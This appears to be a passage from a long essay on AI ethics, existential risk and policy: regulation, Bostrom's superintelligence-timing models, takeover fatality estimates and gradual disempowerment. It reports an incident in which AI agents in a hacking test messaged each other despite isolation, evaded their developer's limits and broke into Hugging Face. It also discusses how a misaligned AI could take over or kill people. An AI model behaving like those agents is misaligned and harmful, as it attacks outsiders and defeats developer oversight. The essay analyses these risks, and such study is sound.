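The record on legislation is mixed too. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring and lending, were due in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 and August 2028. An AI ethicist could fairly complain that people already suffering harm must wait longest.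 But the European Commission cited late technical standards and the burden on business when it proposed the delay, so extinction warnings are unlikely to have caused it.

### Small harms that add up

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that each camp needs the other. Policies and collaborations for today's problems could shape how governments handle far more powerful systems, so those who fear catastrophe should care about getting this early work right. People who work on today's problems could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

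Present-day AI harms may also contribute directly to future catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, though it leaves the size of the effect to later work. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, goes further. She distinguishes decisive risk, where a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, where many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

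Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake video has made it hard to believe anything. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets that were already unstable collapse, riots follow, and people distrust official information too much to cooperate. Countries busy with their own crises can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved. (This differs from gradual disempowerment, where people lose control little by little without any collapse.)

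Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that nobody could ever rebuild. A longtermist would treat a collapse like extinction only if it were permanent. For someone who counts only the living, a collapse that kills billions is nearly as bad if civilisation recovers in 300 years as if it never recovers, so the accumulative argument is stronger on the person-affecting view.

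Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk still gives only partial support to work on present harms. Software that undermines trust in elections could plausibly contribute to the collapse of civilisation, but software that unfairly refuses people flats probably couldn't, and Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. Being unfairly refused a home is bad enough in itself, so an AI ethicist would be unwise to base the case for protecting tenants on the survival of civilisation. Her two types of risk also need different institutions. For decisive risk she recommends central control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risk a network of regulators who watch separate sectors and share what they find.

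### Three measures compared

Bias audits mainly help people whom AI harms now. Since 2023, New York City has barred employers from using automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group. If a tool passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75, and American regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. Employers must publish the results, which gives rejected applicants evidence they could not collect alone. A misaligned system could still score a perfect 1, so audits help prevent catastrophe only indirectly, by giving outsiders practice in examining systems that companies would prefer to keep private.

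A pause in training more powerful systems is aimed mainly at future harm. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have left GPT-4 and weaker systems in use, so it would not have helped anyone already cheated, watched or replaced by an existing system. It might have protected people whose jobs only a later model could do. But its main purpose was to give researchers time to make stronger systems safe, and anyone who thinks those systems are a fantasy will see only its drawbacks.

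Incident reporting can serve both people concerned about present harms and people concerned about future catastrophe, depending on what counts as an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool built on one of these models could therefore qualify, and so could an AI agent permanently disabling part of a power grid. Reports of present harms can help regulators see when many separate complaints have one cause. People who fear an AI takeover need reports of smaller failures, if any come first, because no one could learn from a takeover that killed everyone.

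California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, defines a reportable incident much more narrowly. It gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not cover discrimination, so AI ethicists have much less reason to value it.

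An incident in July 2026 shows why both groups might want a broad definition. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company where Mitchell worked when she criticised the pause letter. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and about 700 joined the attack. For Hugging Face this was a present-day harm like any other break-in, and the company had an interest in finding out who was responsible.

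The attack is also evidence about loss of control, because the agents evaded the limits their developer had set, cooperated without permission and attacked an outsider. It is weak evidence that AI would try to seize power, since the agents were already in a hacking test and METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how it was scored. But a developer that can't keep its agents inside a test has a problem whatever the agents' goal.

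California's law may not have required anyone to report this. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage must be reported only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Removing those conditions for attacks on outsiders would help the next company whose systems an AI agent enters and give safety researchers a record of nonfatal failures.

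## How long to delay superintelligence, for present people and for future ones

Audits and incident reports place little burden on people now alive, but many of them could die if superintelligence is delayed and the AI would have cured their diseases. So two people who agree that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and agree on how likely that is, can still disagree about how much of the risk to accept.

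### Why a long future makes waiting cheap

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) opens with an apparent argument for hurrying. If an average star could support 10 billion people, the roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could support 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would therefore mean that more than 10 trillion people never live.

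Bostrom concludes that a total utilitarian should care far more about safety than about advancing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and nobody can delay technology by more than decades. If the future is a billion years long, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1 per cent of it, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

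For people now alive, the answer depends on whether a breakthrough in life extension could come in their lifetimes. If it couldn't, each of them would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, which Bostrom considers a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty and disease. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of such a breakthrough below 1 per cent, and those who benefited might live for an enormously long time. Present people would then have much more to lose from extinction, but also a reason to hurry, because they have to be alive when the breakthrough comes. Bostrom says a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, while someone who counts only the living has to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age.

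### Now or never

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tries to calculate when to build superintelligence, leaving future generations aside. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

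His simplest model allows two choices: launch superintelligence today, or never. Without it, people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so at that rate the average person would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If *x* is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

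(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

If success adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years are also twice as good as life is now.

Much of the criticism focused on the 97 per cent figure. Bostrom replied that it is only the level of risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that calling it an "acceptable" risk would be highly misleading. That is fair, because hardly anyone has to choose between launching today and never launching, when they could also wait until launching is safer.

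### The best time to launch

In Bostrom's second model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. It has four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub>, the share of people who die each year before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 per cent;
- *m*<sub>1</sub>, the share who die each year after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400;
- *P*, the catastrophe probability if the launch happens now;
- *r*, the rate at which safety research reduces *P*.

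Waiting a little longer makes sense as long as it saves more life than it costs. The cost is *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*), the share of people who die in the meantime and would have survived the launch. The benefit is *rP*, the fall in the catastrophe probability, plus a small amount for the time people live while they wait. The two are equal when

*P* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

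and that is the best moment to launch. If *P* is already lower, people should launch at once.

The following example uses Bostrom's formula but is not his own. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. People now alive do best if the launch comes once the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent, after about eight months.

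Now consider someone who cares only that humanity survives. Deaths from old age don't count as a cost for this person, since other people will be born. The cost of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, may wipe out humanity first. If *h* is the yearly chance of that, the same reasoning gives *P* = *h*/(*h* + *r*). Assuming that *h* is 0.1 per cent, the best moment to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to 0.9 per cent, after about 29 years. (Ord's estimates leave roughly 7 per cent a century for everything except AI, so 0.1 per cent a year may be a little high. Using his figure lengthens the wait to about 32 years.)

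Although the two people agree about every fact in the example, they disagree because 2.5 per cent of individuals die each year in Bostrom's model, while humanity has only a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best launch for present people | Best launch for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 8 months, at 18.6% risk | 29 years, at 0.9% risk |
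| Success adds only 20 years of life | 11 years, at 6.4% | 29 years, at 0.9% |
| Safety research halves the risk each year | 2.6 years, at 3.4% | 7 years, at 0.14% |
| Safety research removes 1% of the risk each year | At once, at 20% | 79 years, at 9% |

Faster safety research brings the two dates closer together, so both sides gain from it. Slow research moves them further apart, because present people don't have time to wait for it and humanity does. The starting risk also matters. If it were 1 per cent, present people would launch at once, and someone concerned with humanity's survival would wait only about seven months. With safety improving by a tenth each year, the two sides mainly disagree when the risk is between roughly 1 and 19 per cent. Ord's 10 per cent estimate and the 5 per cent median from surveys of AI researchers both fall within that range.

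### Two earlier models

The formula for humanity's survival comes from a model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites. In this model, an aligned superintelligence protects humanity from every other danger and a misaligned one causes extinction. Waiting is then best as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a successful launch is greater than the yearly risk from other dangers.

Binder also noticed that governments or companies worried about their own survival will accept more risk than is good for humanity. In the example above, a state that believes it has a 1 per cent chance each year of being destroyed by an enemy would launch after about eight years, at a risk of nearly 9 per cent. A new safety technique could make things worse if it lowered the risk enough to persuade such a state to launch but not enough to make launching good for everyone else.

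Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), models a different choice. AI speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs, so a planner has to decide when to switch it off. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. If they value it little, growth does not justify much danger. But the planner tolerates far more total risk if AI also makes people live longer. In both this model and Bostrom's, the case for taking large risks on behalf of the living relies heavily on longer lives.

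### How many people die while the world waits

Bostrom's timing model exaggerates what present people lose by waiting a few years. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average of 40 years left to live but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. Most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, while his model implies over 200 million.

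This makes a large difference to the example. The first year of waiting lowers the catastrophe probability from 20 to 18 per cent, which saves 166 million of the 8.3 billion people alive in expectation. During that year 62 million people die, of whom about 50 million would have survived a launch. So present people gain roughly three times as much as they lose. If 200 million people really died each year, gains and losses would be nearly equal, which is why the best delay for present people in the model is only eight months.

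The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older. If we account for this using the United Nations projection, they do best with a launch after nine or ten years, when the risk has fallen to about 7 per cent. This correction, which is not in the paper, closes about a third of the gap between the two dates and leaves them almost twenty years apart.

How much each side loses by giving way also matters. Even with Bostrom's death rate, present people lose only about 2 per cent of their expected years of life by waiting five years instead of eight months, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 81 to 88 per cent. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations, they could wait 11 years, and humanity's chance would rise to 93 per cent. With the corrected death rate, they lose about an eighth of their expected years by waiting 29 years,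 compared with about 7 per cent by launching at once. So a little concern for future generations changes the best launch date a lot, while present people lose relatively little.

### Impatience, better lives and fear of death

So far, a year of life in the 31st century has counted as much as next year. Many people discount the distant future, which makes them less willing to risk the years they expect to have anyway. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay at different discount rates, and also covers the case where life after the launch is twice as good as life now. These are the results when safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year.

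| Discount rate | Starting risk 20%, same quality of life | 20%, life twice as good | 50%, same quality | 50%, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% a year | 1.7 years | At once | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% a year | 2.6 years | At once | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% a year | 3.8 years | At once | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Discounting makes the best delay longer when the only gain is a longer life, because most of that gain is centuries away. In the last column, where life also becomes twice as good straight after the launch, discounting makes the best delay shorter. All these figures use the high death rate. With the corrected rate, the best delay rises from none to a little over two years when the discount rate is 3 per cent, the starting risk is 20 per cent and life becomes twice as good.

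Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He says few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he values each extra year of life less than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This lengthens the best delays somewhat, but he reports that it does not overturn his main result.

But his version of risk aversion is mild. With the typical value he uses, a person would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan. Someone with 40 years left and small children would probably refuse. Economists estimate these values by asking people to compare ordinary lifespans, usually measured in decades, so applying them to a choice between 40 years and 1,400 goes far beyond the evidence.

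### Whose death counts for more

The best date also depends on how long a person expects to live. In the example, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch at any risk below 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left should want the risk to fall to 13 per cent first, which takes about four years. Even four years is probably too short a wait, since few young people die within the next decade.

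Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off, as many public policies do, would bring the best launch date forward. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well. The old and sick also can't wait for better odds. He notes that people in poor countries are younger on average, which would favor waiting, but not by enough to fully make up for their shorter lives.

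The priority could instead favour a later launch. Suppose it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little to a life that was already full. On this view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", the best date would be significantly later, because old people would gain less from a launch and young people would risk losing years they need. He replies that old age seems to have little value mainly because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a year's life in exchange for excellent health.

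This is a good reply to the full-cup view, but the argument from priority has another weakness. It assumes that poor people would get the treatments. Bostrom mentions that the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but sets the issue aside. A launch would put everyone on Earth at risk. If the treatments reached only rich countries, poor people would have borne that risk for very little benefit, and priority to the worse off would be a reason to wait until somebody had settled who would get the treatments.

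### Pausing late

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate, so Bostrom divides the wait into two periods: the years before anyone can build superintelligence, and a possible pause between having such a system and deploying it widely. He expects rapid progress at the start of the pause, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. In his model, progress is very fast for a few weeks or months, fast for about a year, back to its old rate for several years, and very slow after that.

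For people now alive, the best pause usually lasts months or a few years. In several scenarios, moving quickly through the earlier period is also best for them, because they reach the fast progress sooner. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Longtermists can accept half of the slogan. If delay improves safety more at the end of development than at the beginning, a pause should come late, whether or not future people count. But longtermists have little reason to move quickly before the pause, because safety research also makes progress then and each extra year adds only about 0.1 percentage points of risk from other causes. They would also continue the pause long after rapid safety progress had ended.

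Testing could help decide when to end a pause. Bostrom models a system whose starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent. Researchers test it each time they remove another fifth of the risk, and its probability of failing equals the remaining risk. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

These tests are much more useful to people who would launch at a 15 per cent risk than to people waiting for 0.9 per cent. A system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five. Bostrom says the tests can separate terrible systems from the rest but usually can't tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. That may be good enough for people who would accept 15 per cent, but confirming a risk as low as 0.9 per cent would take hundreds of passes, or a much better kind of test.

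### Servitude and unequal gambles

In Bostrom's models, launching superintelligence leads to either death or a long, healthy life. Readers of the paper objected that some people could end up worse than dead. An AI that reliably obeys a small group might let that group keep everyone else in servitude, and life-extending medicine could make the servitude last for centuries. Other readers doubted this, since nobody would need servants if machines did all the work. The critics answered that some powerful people want to dominate others for its own sake.

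Even a small chance of such an outcome can greatly lower the now-or-never threshold. If 1,400 years of servitude are as bad as 1,400 years of health are good, a 5 per cent chance of servitude lowers the threshold from 97 to 87 per cent. If the servitude is ten times as bad as that, the threshold falls to 42 per cent.

Bostrom lists coups and totalitarian control among the ways a pause could go wrong, so it is inconsistent to give them no weight as dangers of launching. He deliberately leaves out what he calls arcane considerations, such as simulation theory and infinite ethics, but that doesn't justify this omission, because tyranny is not arcane. Including these dangers wouldn't necessarily favour delay, however. Alignment research may make AI obey its owners without making the owners any kinder, so waiting reduces the risk of tyranny only if people use the time to limit what those owners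 can do.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of people the launch is expected to kill. A launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is then equivalent to one that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years. Most people would call the second launch an atrocity. Yet if future generations matter even slightly, the first is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to have children. The same argument applies at lower risks. In the example, launching after eight months is equivalent to killing 18.6 per cent of humanity, about 1.5 billion people, to extend everyone else's lives.

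Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers are the same. He added that a lottery would produce extremely unequal results, which some egalitarians object to even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

Both replies are reasonable, but they weaken his calculation. If it matters how people die and how equal the results are, expected years of life aren't enough to decide when to launch. The comparison with surgery has a related problem, because a patient decides about their own operation, while a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone.

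Häggström's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!* is about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree, though not everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also thinks Bostrom's paper mistakes what people want. He says most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider that people care about others, and argues that grandparents who want a delay for their grandchildren roughly balance grandchildren who want a launch for their grandparents. But as Häggström points out, this leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born.

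Bostrom has said that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and that he was examining one part of a more complicated morality. Häggström finds this evasive, because policymakers could use the paper as a reason to hurry. His worry is understandable, but a philosopher who shows what a popular view implies hasn't recommended it. Bostrom also states in the paper's conclusion that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

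### How much depends on longer lives

In this example, the case for speed relies heavily on life extension. If superintelligence adds 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the best delay for them rises from eight months to 11 years, even with the high death rate. If it adds no years and makes life no better, it is best for them never to launch it.

Critics called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, and some thought that success would bring far longer lives. Above a few centuries, though, the exact number makes little difference. If people would live another 200 years, they should launch after two and a half years, at a risk of 15 per cent. Raising the figure from 1,400 years to a million raises the risk they should accept only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. Whether superintelligence would cure ageing at all matters more, and the paper gives a plausible story about faster medical research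 but no estimate of how likely it is.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would change the result. If everyone became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, a delay of 50 years would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years does now. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely this was, though he modelled safety research in great detail.

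Bostrom answered that progress in longevity medicine has been slow and that new treatments would be hard to spread around the world. In the paper he adds that clinical trials take years, so even advanced AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to lower death rates quickly. He also considers the case where death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 before the launch. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically, because impatience still weighs against waiting. At 1.5 per cent, people would sometimes wait a long time for AI to become very safe.

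Someone who expects to live for centuries even without superintelligence has more to lose from a catastrophe. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, made this point long before the 2026 paper. The notes agree that someone who counts only present people has reason to speed up many technologies, but say that this person should fear existential risk again once there is a modest chance of greatly extending life by specific means. Research on ageing could save people alive today, and each success would make them more willing to wait for safe AI, so both sides have a reason to support it.

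### Barnett's case for speed

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, goes further than Bostrom. He thinks that policy should usually benefit the billions of people alive now or soon to be born, and that a pause would do them grave harm by delaying cures. MacAskill feared that warnings about present lives would encourage this attitude. Barnett rejects longtermism because it implies that, if there could be 10<sup>23</sup> future people, everyone now alive counts for almost nothing by comparison. He finds that ghastly, and says he would still reject longtermism if he thought AI were more dangerous.

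Others disputed whether a pause harms anyone. They argued that a scientist who retires a year before finding a cure does not harm the patients who then die, so neither does a government that slows research. Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. He is right that forcibly stopping someone from helping differs from declining to help. But a surgeon's operation endangers only the patient, while building superintelligence could kill bystanders, and governments routinely stop people from doing things that carry that risk.

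Barnett accepts that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. The example supports him if the risk is low enough. At a starting risk of 5 per cent, present people should launch at once even with the corrected death rate, while someone concerned only with humanity's survival should wait 16 years. At 20 per cent, present people, whom Barnett wants to protect, would gain from waiting.

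### How long the actual proposals would wait

The 2023 pause letter asked for a delay of at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that the industry should coordinate on the pace of progress and spoke of gaining an extra year or two. This was a change of emphasis from his earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Häggström had criticised for describing a long list of dangers while insisting on pushing ahead.

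Both views can support an extra two years of delay, though a longtermist would want many more. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting two years lowers it by 3.8 percentage points. That would save about 315 million expected lives among people now alive, while about 125 million people would die during the wait. Even with Bostrom's much higher death rate, present people would lose only about a quarter of 1 per cent of their expected years of life compared with the date that would be best for them.

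These gains depend on what happens during the delay. A two-year delay might lower the risk very little if AI companies did no extra safety research. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or better chips might accumulate and make progress more explosive once the pause ended. He thinks it is safest for a company ahead of its rivals to use that lead for safety work, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. A longer pause would need an agreement between companies or governments, and he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking compliance.

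Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calling for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, their treaty would have no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. He fears that such a ban would become permanent. The people in charge might always be healthy and fairly young, with good reasons of their own to wait a little longer, and enforcing the ban might require a dangerous amount of surveillance and control.

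Yudkowsky and Soares don't need longtermism to justify a very long delay, because they regard disaster as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence soon. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case with a starting risk of 99 per cent. At a 3 per cent discount rate, the best delay for present people is then about 18 years if safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, and 97 years if it removes a hundredth. If research achieves nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Hardly anyone alive today would see the end of a 97-year wait, but at that level of risk they would do better to live out their normal lives. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore settle most of their disagreement with better evidence about the risk and how fast research can reduce it. Such evidence wouldn't settle a disagreement between two people who both put the risk at 10 per cent,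 if one is thinking of everybody now alive and the other of everyone who might come later.

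## AI takeovers that leave people alive, or leave a civilisation behind

In Bostrom's simplest model, a failed launch immediately kills everyone. But an AI takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power, might leave many people alive, or it might kill everyone and leave behind a civilisation of machines whose lives have some value. How bad a takeover would be therefore depends on whether present people survive and whether anything valuable comes afterwards.

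The convergence claim is strongest if everyone dies and nothing of value follows, because the loss is then almost complete on both views. The claim is harder to defend if people survive or a civilisation remains. Someone who counts only the living could be content if today's people are comfortable, even if humanity has no future. A longtermist might think that a flourishing machine civilisation makes up for much of what extinction destroys.

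### Would a misaligned AI kill everyone?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares gives three reasons why an AI indifferent to humans would probably kill us. It could get more energy from plants and animals than it would spend collecting it. Enclosing the sun to capture all its light would freeze the Earth, even if the AI never touched the planet. People who had built one superintelligence might also build a rival, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill them than to watch them forever.

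A common reply to the claim that AI would kill everyone is that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares answers that the number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and that the remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around. An AI that enjoyed having us around would let us live, but he thinks making it care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

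Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied under the essay that the chance of a takeover killing billions of people was closer to 50 per cent than 99. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A very weak preference for keeping people alive would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well.

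This shows that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources, but it doesn't show that an AI would want to. In another exchange with Soares, Christiano argued that humans are the only example we have of very intelligent minds, and that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to helping weaker creatures. He therefore finds it odd to be confident that AI would be a million times less kind. Soares suspects that human kindness is a quirk few other minds would share. He thinks an AI might care about something like people but replace us with a version that suits it better, which he counts as killing us. Christiano thinks this exaggerates how hard it is to be kind, since anyone trying to help creatures who plainly hate the help would normally try something else. With a single species as evidence, neither can justify a probability close to zero or one that an AI would want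 to spare people.

Even an AI with some kindness might kill people if the stakes were higher. Christiano thought the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover was a war between AI systems, in which a few days' advantage could decide which side wins. A fairly weak AI might also kill people during the takeover because it couldn't otherwise be sure of winning.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that taking over the world is difficult and takes a lot of resources, so very few goals make it worthwhile. An AI trying to raise Amazon's market share, for example, might sell people far too many things without ever finding that killing them was the best plan. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the common assumption that an AI with power would use it against us. Grace's argument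 is a good reason to think a takeover less likely. It is less reassuring about what happens after one, because an AI that has taken over is probably one of the few whose goals made it worthwhile.

### How many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, written in 2025 for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate how many people a takeover would kill. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. The table gives his estimates for three causes of death.

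| Cause | How it might happen | Estimate, given a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | The AI boils the oceans or strips the Earth for materials | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including a 15% chance of extinction |
| Hostile preferences | The AI wants people dead, or alters them so much that they are no longer themselves | 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction |
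| The takeover itself | The AI kills people to win or keep power, or earlier attempts fail bloodily | About 25% of people die on average, with a 5% chance of extinction, if industrial expansion has not already caused it |

Together these give roughly a 25 per cent chance that a takeover causes extinction. In the other 75 per cent of takeovers, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51 per cent.

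The figure for industrial expansion rests on Greenblatt's guess of an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to keep people alive. It might care a little about them, or it might expect aliens or other powerful beings to reward it for sparing them. He allows a 20 per cent chance that a slight reason isn't enough, because the AI is in a hurry, is competing with other AIs, or never gets round to something so unimportant. Multiplying 85 per cent by the remaining 80 per cent gives a nearly 70 per cent chance that people survive the expansion. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the AI might care a lot about people, or might not want to expand quickly.

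A commenter on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With 12 per cent in Greenblatt's multiplication, industrial expansion would kill most people in about 90 per cent of takeovers. So a single guess about AI motives accounts for most of the difference between a takeover that half of us survive and one that hardly anybody survives.

Another writer who responded to Greenblatt expected 89 per cent of people to die in a takeover. They gave a 29 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. The 89 per cent seems to come from dividing the expected deaths (33 per cent of people) by the combined chance of the first two outcomes (37 per cent). If so, it leaves out takeovers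 that spare almost everyone, which are the ones in dispute. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people at 50 per cent, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

These differences matter fairly little for public spending. Shulman and Thornley assumed that a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of humanity, which is close to Greenblatt's average, and their case for a modest AI safety budget could hold with a much lower figure. Greenblatt says that expecting 25 per cent of people to die instead of 90 probably shouldn't change what you do much, because even the survivors would have lost control of the future.

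That is true for a longtermist, but for someone who counts only the living, going from 90 to 25 per cent removes nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths. The lower figure can also affect how long they want to wait for superintelligence. A commenter worried that people who heard Christiano's 50 per cent would selfishly prefer an even chance of a long and pleasant life under a misaligned AI to a pause during which they would die of old age. With that 50 per cent, and if survivors lived well, a 20 per cent risk of takeover would be only a 10 per cent risk of death for present people in Bostrom's timing models. Someone who cares who controls the future would still count the whole 20 per cent.

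How many people a takeover would kill also affects what campaigners can honestly tell the public. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who ends up with distant galaxies. Falsely telling them that they will almost certainly die, the commenter said, would frighten them into supporting a cause they might otherwise rank lower. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target will soon kill everybody. Soares denied misleading anyone, because he does expect everyone to die. He also doubts that people would, on reflection, care mainly about having pleasant lives themselves. The commenter is still right that campaigners should not exaggerate the risk of death. Alexander's claim that AI "might kill you and everyone you know" does not exaggerate it, because a 50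 per cent chance of death in a takeover easily justifies "might".

### Losing control without violence

People could also lose control without any AI seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests largely because they need people to run them. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American GDP, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose to companies that don't. People then lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces.

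Governments would change for similar reasons. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to educate its citizens or keep them content, as is already the case in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Human soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces wouldn't face that risk. Culture might also drift once AI systems write most of the stories and news and provide much of the companionship.

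The obvious remedies can make things worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, it would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think that the companies would also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making it harder to reverse course. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so solving the technical problem of alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

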